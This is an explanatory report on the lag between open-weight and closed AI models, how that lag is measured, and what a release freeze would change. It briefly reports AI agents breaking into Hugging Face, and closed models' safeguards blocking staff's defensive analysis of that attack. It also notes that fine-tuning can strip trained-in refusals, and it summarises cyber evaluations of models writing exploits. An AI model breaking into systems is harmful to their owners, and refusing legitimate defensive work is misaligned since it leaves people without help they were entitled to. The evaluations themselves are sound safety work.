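# How far open-weight AI models trail the closed frontier, and what halting new releases would change

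## What are open weights, and what would a release freeze stop?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download and run. Weights (or parameters) are the numbers that a neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns during training. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Closed models are stronger, but the gap is small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model as of 3 December 2026 matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. A release freeze would halt the publication of new weights but leave those already published in place.

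A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. During training, a program compares these probabilities with real text and adjusts each weight slightly so that the next guess is better. The weights are fixed once the developer stops training. They are expensive to produce, but the software that does the multiplying is generic and free, so anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model.

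Running an open model can take a great deal of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in early November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. They fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, and consumer graphics cards have practically no chance of running the model, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Like most large models of 2026, Kimi is a "mixture of experts". It uses only about 104 billion of its weights for a given word, which saves computation, but all 2.8 trillion must be available because the next word may need different ones.

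Other strong models need less hardware. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time, and runs on two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips even in its most compressed version, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. People without such machines use a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access. Because any host can offer the same model, competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* uses this point to explain why Chinese models have spread so widely.

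### What a holder can do that an API user cannot

Someone who holds the weights can run the model offline. A hospital or law firm can therefore use it without records leaving the building, and no supplier can raise the price, limit the number of requests or close the account.

The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A common shortcut, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If a layer of the model is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of numbers, LoRA might train two narrow tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. That requires learning about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* estimates that the work takes some hours on a single high-end chip, which is reasonable for models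 that fit on one chip but far too low for Kimi. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which models customers can fine-tune and what data they can use.

Inspecting a model's internals also requires its weights. A researcher who has them can record the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a sentence, alter some of them, and see how the answer changes. An API typically returns little more than the answer.

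The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse certain requests and can also run filters that check its inputs and outputs. Anyone who downloads open weights gets the model without the developer's filters. The refusals are stored in the weights, so further training can overwrite them. A developer who wants a limit to last therefore has to build it in before publication, ideally by keeping the skill out of the model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for the same reason.

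Freedom from the filters also has defensive uses. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main website on which developers share models. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face's staff asked closed frontier models to help analyse the attack, but safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis on their own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

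Finally, a holder can keep a version permanently. When DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash in September, it announced that all API requests for the older V4-Pro would go to the new model from 14 September. The new model may well be better, as DeepSeek believes, but programs tuned to V4-Pro's quirks and attempts to repeat earlier experiments exactly now get answers from a different model, unless they use a downloaded copy of V4-Pro.

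### Open weights and open source

News reports often call all of these models "open source", which overstates how open they are. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires the parameters, code and training-data information that others need to use, study, modify and share the system, as Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) explains. The browser maker Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the training-data information the definition requires (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026).

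Some models are fully open. The American institute AI2 publishes its OLMo models with their training data, training code and evaluation methods, and a Swiss public consortium has released a national model in the same way. An outsider with enough computing power could retrain OLMo from scratch with one change to the data or code and measure the effect. Kimi and DeepSeek come as finished models that outsiders can adapt and study, but outsiders can't check what went into them or easily build their successors. This would matter a lot under a freeze, because most holders would have good models but only a partial account of how to build better ones.

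### Who publishes at the end of 2026

Chinese laboratories publish open weights most steadily. Moonshot publishes the Kimi series, Z.ai publishes the GLM series, and DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. Xiaomi also publishes large models. Alibaba's Qwen comes in many sizes and is the model other developers most like to build on. They had made more than 170,000 derived models from it by the autumn, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

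Outside China, the list has grown quickly. Amazon's launch post for Ergo, its first open-weight model of this class, compared it with open-weight models from the French company Mistral (Mistral Large 4), Nvidia (Nemotron 3 Ultra), Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling 2 Small) and Meta (Amazon, 2026). Meta had released the weights of its Llama models up to Llama 4, then replaced them in April 2026 with Muse Spark, whose weights it did not release. It returned to open weights in August with the smaller Muse Glimmer (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*) and released Muse Spark Open in October.

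OpenAI and Google release the weights of some less capable models but keep their best models closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss, from 2025, and Google's Gemma 4 are open for download, while GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models are closed. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, only to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A developer can't screen users this way after releasing a model's weights. Anthropic keeps all its Claude models closed. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading American laboratories do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another.

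### What kind of freeze?

"Halt new releases" can mean different things depending on who halts, which models they withhold, what else they withhold, and whether the halt is voluntary.

A freeze in China alone would have effects well beyond China, because American developers build on Chinese weights. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open releases above 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that their publishers had fine-tuned, compressed or converted for particular chips, according to a Hugging Face study reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Muse Spark Open and Ergo came out after the study's count and may have reduced this dependence. A freeze in the United States alone would reduce the supply of large open models less, because Chinese laboratories would keep releasing them.

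A freeze could also cover every model or only those above some threshold. Covering every model would be an enormous task. Hugging Face had 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later, according to 华尔街见闻. That is roughly 75,000 new models a month, many of them older models fine-tuned by users. Models under one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads where the size is known, and those above 100 billion account for one per cent. A threshold near the frontier would therefore leave most everyday use unaffected and still stop nearly all the releases that determine how far open models trail closed ones.

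Deciding where to set the threshold is harder. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, draft Chinese export rules of October 2026 would require a licence for any model that meets one of three criteria: two trillion parameters or more, 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, or a place in the top ten of a leaderboard. Kimi K3.1 Pro is over the two-trillion-parameter line, while Ergo and Muse Spark Open are under it. Size alone would be a poor guide, because a limit that covers the frontier models one year may miss those of the next. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, beats the company's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, on the benchmarks that DeepSeek published.

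Weights are also only part of what these companies give away. DeepSeek published a technical report alongside V4.1-Flash. It later released the production code it uses to serve the model on Huawei's chips, according to *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. A freeze on weights alone would still allow both. The Chinese draft also covers key checkpoints (snapshots of a model saved during training), source code, architecture designs and training methods, according to the Beijing law firm JT&N's reading in *技術出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The scope of a freeze would determine whom it affects, because papers on how to train a model are most useful to laboratories with the computing power to act on them, while the weights matter most to nearly everyone else.

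Finally, developers might stop voluntarily or under a government order. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in the spring was a small voluntary freeze, which it later reversed. The Manhattan Institute complains that American releases are voluntary and one-off, so nobody can plan around the next one. An order could also stop companies that want to keep releasing weights, such as several Chinese laboratories for which openness is nearly the whole strategy. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with winning them trust and users around the world, at a cost in revenue.

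### Why people think of a war

Scenarios for a broad freeze usually involve a war between the United States and China, partly because those two countries produce most of the open models that people download. According to figures cited by the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models made up 36.5 per cent. The two governments could therefore together stop most of the flow of new models.

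In peacetime, each government has a good reason to let releases continue. If one side stops, developers everywhere build on the other side's models, and the side that stopped loses users and influence without making the technology any scarcer. War would weaken that reason. The enemy's army and intelligence services can also use publicly released models, and market share in a hostile country is worth little when trade has collapsed. Officials already use the security argument. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry defending the October draft by pointing to the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. In a war, both governments could separately decide to stop releases, without a treaty or mutual trust.

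This scenario is plausible, but it is not a forecast. Even at war, either side might keep publishing its weaker models so that neutral countries depend on them. It might also share weights privately with allies. A US or Chinese order would not bind Mistral, which is based in Paris, so a freeze by both powers would be broad but incomplete.

### Publication stops, training goes on

A release freeze would stop developers from publishing new model weights. Developers could still do all the work that comes before publication, and people could keep doing everything they now do with weights that are already public.

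The launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates what a freeze would stop. Moonshot released the model in its apps and API on 23 October 2026, promised the weights by 4 November, and published them on time. For those twelve days, Moonshot sold access to the model, but nobody outside the company could download it. Had a freeze begun on 24 October, the weights would have remained unreleased, but Moonshot could have gone on selling K3.1 Pro and training its next model. China's draft export controls also exclude use through an API or app, according to Shivam (2026), *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

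Halting training would be a much more drastic measure than freezing releases. Someone would have to monitor data centres and stop training there, at closed companies as well as open ones. That would keep the frontier from advancing, whereas a release freeze would only keep new weights from becoming available for the public to download.

During a freeze, people who hold older weights could also still improve them. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training the earlier Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, much further. In principle anyone with K3 could have attempted the same, though few have Moonshot's computing power or its training exercises, which spanned hundreds of fields. Hosts would keep serving the models they have, and no order could recall the copies on private disks.

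A fine-tuned version of an old model is a new set of weights, so a strict freeze would forbid people to share it. Its maker could still use it privately without anyone knowing.

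## How many months do open-weight models trail on general capability?

Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models two to seven months behind the closed frontier on general capability. Some of that spread comes from the tests researchers use, and a surprising amount from how they count the lag. The effect of a release freeze would depend partly on the size of the gap when the freeze began.

### From a score to a number of months

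Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag as the time from the first date any closed model scored at least as high to the open model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and Sebastian Raschka's tracker both use this method. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The lag would have been 52 days if he had counted to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, instead of to the day the weights came out.

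The capability gap is the difference in score on a single date, so calculating it doesn't require earlier scores. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model on Raschka's tracker, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points. That gap is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. In early 2025 Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, compared OpenAI's o1 with Phi-4, the best downloadable model on the same tests. o1 led by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. The size of the gap therefore depends on the test, and neither figure measures how long open models would need to catch up.

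### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark gives only a partial measure of the gap, because an open-weight model can lead on one and trail well behind on another. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, IT之家 printed its results beside those of closed models. Kimi scored 65.7 to Claude Fable 5.1's 57.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, but 39.4 to Fable's 55.1 on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions.

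A benchmark also stops distinguishing the best models once they answer nearly every question correctly, and older models score close to zero on the harder test that replaces it. This makes it difficult to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining some three dozen benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. It treats each model as having a single capability, C, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which captures how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is then

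score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Suppose α is 1, an easy test has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 2. A model with capability 0 should score 50 per cent on the easy test and 12 per cent on the hard one, while a model with capability 2 should score 88 and 50 per cent. Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that best fit all the known results. If enough models have results on both tests, the program can estimate how far apart the tests are in difficulty and place models with results on only one of them on the same scale.

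Epoch AI sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, yet the best scores rise in a nearly straight line over time. Converting points into months would make little sense without this steady rise. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the frontier has gained 14 points a year, according to Epoch.

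Epoch's scores shift a little whenever it adds results and recalculates, so comparisons are safest within one edition of its table. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 scored 139.6 in the October 2025 table and 142.2 in the May 2026 table.

### Epoch's estimates since 2024

In 2024 Epoch estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. It based this on benchmark scores and training compute for hundreds of notable models released since 2018, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*. Epoch's main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

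By October 2025 Epoch AI had used the ECI to produce a much shorter estimate of 3.5 months, which it rounded to three, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch drew one line through the best closed scores over time and another through the best open scores. It took the average horizontal distance between the lines as the lag and the average vertical distance as the capability gap, which was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

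A good part of the apparent fall in the lag, from a year to a quarter of a year, has to come from the method, because the October estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes much of the period behind the earlier report. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, can be sixteen months behind, 71 days behind or not behind at all, depending on what it has to match and how closely. Open developers took sixteen months to match GPT-4, which led the ECI for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI. The frontier had moved so little that Llama was still close to the top. It scored 128 on the ECI, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time, scored 130. Epoch treated the two as level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September, whereas Raschka's tracker has Llama 71 days behind at its release.

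In October Epoch also warned that its latest gap was probably too large, because it lacked enough results to score newer open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Epoch was right that it was missing stronger open models, since a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scores 145.8 in the May 2026 table, well above DeepSeek's R1. But gpt-oss-120b was not one of them, as it scores 140.8, below R1.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, which covers 1 January to 28 May, gives an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch called this slightly larger than its October finding. But the two estimates don't establish that the lag grew, because four months lies inside the October interval and Epoch averaged over days this time instead of over score levels.

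Epoch AI has not updated the general figure since May. *Open-weight models*, its list of its work on the subject up to 29 October 2026, includes only narrower estimates after that, such as a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills.

Epoch AI also reports that, on the same index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. That comparison leaves out American open models such as Llama and includes closed Chinese ones such as Qwen3-Max, so it measures the gap between countries rather than between open and closed models.

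### How can eight points be four months?

The May 2026 figures look inconsistent at first. Epoch likens the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026, eight and a half months apart. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points takes about seven months. Yet Epoch reports a lag of four. These are the scores from its table that matter here:

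| Release date | Model | Access | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | closed | 150.00 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 153.45 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | closed | 154.19 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | closed | 155.89 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 156.63 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | closed | 157.73 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | open | 151.60 |
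| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | closed | 159.35 |

On 28 May 2026, the last day Epoch counted, the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 7.75 points lower, close to the average gap of 8.

Kimi K2.6 scores above GPT-5, which was the top closed model until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. The last day on which no closed model beat Kimi's score was therefore 17 November. Counted from then to 28 May, Kimi's lag is 192 days, or 6.3 months. This is shorter than OpenAI's eight and a half months because the frontier rises in steps, and Kimi's lag leaves out the 102 days GPT-5 spent at the top. The later end date of 28 May, five weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, offsets part of this difference.

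This fits with Epoch's own check. When Epoch counted an open model as caught up only if its best-estimate score was higher than the closed model's, the average lag was six months.

Epoch's allowance for noise accounts for the other two months. ECI scores are uncertain, and the interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. Epoch draws a random sample from its benchmark results, recalculates every model's score, and repeats this many times. If the open model beats a closed model in at least 5 per cent of the repetitions, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up, even though the closed model is probably better. Kimi K2.6 is 1.9 points below Gemini 3 Pro and 2.6 below GPT-5.2 Pro. Suppose it beats each of them in at least 5 per cent of the repetitions but beats GPT-5.3 Codex in fewer. The count then starts on 4 February, the day before Codex came out, and the lag on 28 May is 113 days, or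 3.7 months.

Both figures can be correct. Epoch measures the gap in points between two best estimates, but it counts the gap in months back to the most recent frontier that the open model might plausibly have matched.

The allowance in Epoch's rule keeps a negligible difference in score from changing the measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, which is 0.06 below GPT-5. Under the strict rule, it was eight months behind on its release day. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5 and been 4.6 months behind.

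But the allowance for noise can count an open model as equal to a better closed model, and never to a worse one, so noisier scores produce shorter lags. For early 2026, six months seems the fairer central estimate on this index, with four months nearer the low end. Epoch also says its estimate may be too short because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models.

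Some of this is unavoidable because an open model rarely matches a closed model's score exactly. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three possible points of comparison: the next frontier model above the open one, the next one below it, or a smooth line fitted through the data. For Kimi K2.6 on its release day, the model above (Gemini 3 Pro) gives a lag of five months and the model below (GPT-5) gives 8.4. A straight line between them gives 6.8. scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they treat both sides alike, but concedes that the result depends on the line chosen and that a smooth line hides sudden changes of pace.

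### A second index

On 17 June 2026, yaroslavvb calculated the lag separately, using the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Of the 324 open models in the data, 23 scored higher than every earlier open model. The latest of these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51. The first closed model to reach that score was GPT-5.4, 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, 9 points higher.

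This partly confirms Epoch's figure of four months, but the two are measured differently. yaroslavvb requires the closed model to have reached the open model's full score, with no allowance for noise, and measures the lag on the open model's release day, when it is shortest. Epoch allows for noise and averages the lag over every day. Even with the same method, the indices can disagree. By yaroslavvb's method, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the ECI. Four days after its release, DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which was only 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, the shortest lag in yaroslavvb's data.

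The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3, which matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. That figure deserves less weight because DeepSeek V3 beat Claude 3 Opus by more than five points on the ECI, where the first closed models ahead of it, o1-mini and o1-preview, were only three and a half months old. The two results probably differ because yaroslavvb's index relies on today's hard benchmarks, on which, as yaroslavvb acknowledges, older models all score so low that their order is unreliable.

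Artificial Analysis also revises its index from time to time, which makes gaps in points hard to compare across months. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (30 April 2026) reported scores of 54 for the best open models and 60 for GPT-5.5. Seven weeks later the top open model, GLM-5.2, scored only 51 because the scale had changed. Raschka avoids this by using one fixed version, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1, for every model since May 2024.

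Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated a similar lag using data from METR, a research non-profit. METR rates models by the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that they complete half the time. Trends fitted to those data put open models about 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In the same fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones within about a year, which is a reason to be careful with the fit.

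These comparisons also assume that someone can run the best open model. In Mozilla's hardware chart, as Tom's Hardware describes it, the best open model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor is 23 points below. A hobbyist with one graphics processor is much more than four months behind, whether or not new releases stop.

### What the average hides

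A lag drops when someone publishes a stronger open model, then grows by one day every day until the next. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither Kimi nor Claude Fable 5.1 had changed. The lag on release day also varies widely between models. HeadTopics gives Raschka's figures as 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

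Unlike the lag in months, the capability gap stays flat between releases and jumps when either side publishes a better model. A closed release can widen this gap without increasing the lag. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, the gap on the ECI widened from 6.1 to 7.8 points, but the lag did not jump, because closed models had passed Kimi's score months before.

A single open release can narrow the gap considerably. A month after GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored 57, three points below Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. People who relied on downloads had to wait for the weights, as they later did with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot promised K3's weights by 27 July.

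The gap varies even more over longer periods, so a multi-year average would match very few individual months. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla figures showing closed models 8 percentage points ahead across leading benchmarks in January 2024 and half a point ahead that August. The lead was close to zero by February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, but had grown back to 3.3 points by July 2026.

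The starting date of a freeze could therefore matter as much as the average lag. By the strict count on the ECI, a freeze that began on 19 April 2026 would have left the public with GLM-5.1 and more than eight months behind. If it had begun two days later, the public would also have had Kimi K2.6 and started about five months behind.

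## Why do some tests find a longer lag?

Open-weight models usually trail by more on cyber attacks, long tasks and unpublished questions than on the general indices. Most such tests show a lag of four to ten months. In the month it came out, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building web pages) in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But that same month, it did much worse when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked it to write exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, for 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it for none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed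 models achieved it for 20 on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### Single skills and whole attacks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the best open models four to seven months behind, using one set of tests for single skills and another for whole attacks.

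AISI used 70 single-skill tests in areas such as reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest are suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest eight normally require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each test. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

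AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to find its own way from one computer to the next. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far over ten runs as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model at hacking at the time. The lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on whole attacks.

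AISI says the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. It ran those earlier tests internally and gives only the range, so outsiders can't check how much of the fall comes from one or two strong models. For roughly the same period, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight months based on outside data, so AISI's own tests were already showing a longer lag than outside benchmarks.

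Results on the ranges are hard to convert into a lag in months. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The steps take unequal amounts of work, and the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert Kimi's results into a lag, which seems wise, since Kimi's overall cyber rating came from the exploit-writing test alone.

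Other cyber estimates fall in the same range. A study of 291 hacking tasks, for which ten security professionals estimated completion times, put the older GLM-5's lag at 5.7 months, according to Clark's *Import AI 452*. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a lag of that length for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber version of the ECI.

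One result suggests a shorter lag. Anthropic tested several models on 100 private tasks that involve taking control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3 was out by late August, so an open model came close to matching a major advance in under five months, although success rates this low are weak evidence of which of the two is better.

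### Longer lags outside hacking

In April 2026 CAISI, part of the US government's standards agency, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It rated models with a simpler version of the formula behind the ECI, in which each question has a difficulty but no slope of its own, and each field counts equally. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, so Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared to match models only two months old.

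CAISI's next major test showed a shorter lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

These figures call for some caution. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, and notes that the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady gap between the US and China while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. The Trump administration's AI plan does direct CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and testers with no connection to the US government have found similar lags on unpublished questions.

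Kimi K3's estimated lag depends heavily on the test. scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Earlier FrontierMath results also put Chinese open models about seven months behind, according to Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*.

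### Public and private benchmarks

The broadest evidence on unpublished questions comes from a May 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, by the team that created WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. The team set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, where OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to reach a threshold and DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open one, the lag is 4.3 months.

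From about 110 such measurements, the team estimated that open models currently lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. They concluded that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since.

The difference between public and private benchmarks is more useful here than the number of months. A strong open model can cross several thresholds at once, including some that closed models crossed long before. One measured lag for Kimi K2.5 was ten months, though the model as a whole was not that far behind. The team's lags are therefore longer than Epoch's, which are measured from the best closed model that an open one can match. But this affects public and private benchmarks alike, so it can't easily explain why the lag is nearly twice as long for one group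 as for the other.

Problems with the data might explain part of the longer lag. Many of the older scores come from the developers. Some of the private benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, and closed developers may have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers sent them through an API. Such access would raise closed models' scores and exaggerate the lag on private benchmarks. All three benchmarks in the team's reasoning category are also private, so a weakness in open models' reasoning could look like an effect of privacy. Some benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score. The team used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which measurements to keep, then overruled it in several cases, always to include more.

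WeirdML's own results show a longer lag. As Epoch also found, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open model had caught up with the o1 generation eleven months after o1-preview came out, even though R1 had matched o1-preview on several other benchmarks after four months. These results come from a single 2025 benchmark of 19 tasks, and its makers call their conclusions tentative.

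### Leaked questions or training for the test?

Contamination means test questions or their answers ended up in a model's training data. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing its questions, by training on similar ones or by publishing whichever version scores best. Keeping the questions private prevents contamination. It makes tuning harder but still possible, because anyone who knows the style of a puzzle can generate thousands like it.

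CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro help to separate the two:

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | public | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond | science | public | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | software | public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | public | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | software | private | 44% | 60% |
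| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | mostly private | 46% | 63% |

The two software tests fit either explanation. V4 Pro is five points behind on the public one and 16 behind on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The hacking test is harder to explain by contamination, because its questions are public and V4 Pro is still 14 points behind, nearly as much as on PortBench. DeepSeek left this test out of its own report, so it may have trained less for that kind of work. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the questions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

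Part of the difference probably arises because the leading models are close to full marks on the mathematics tests, and public benchmarks tend to be older and easier for them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing all models on one fixed set for a similar reason, which is that each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

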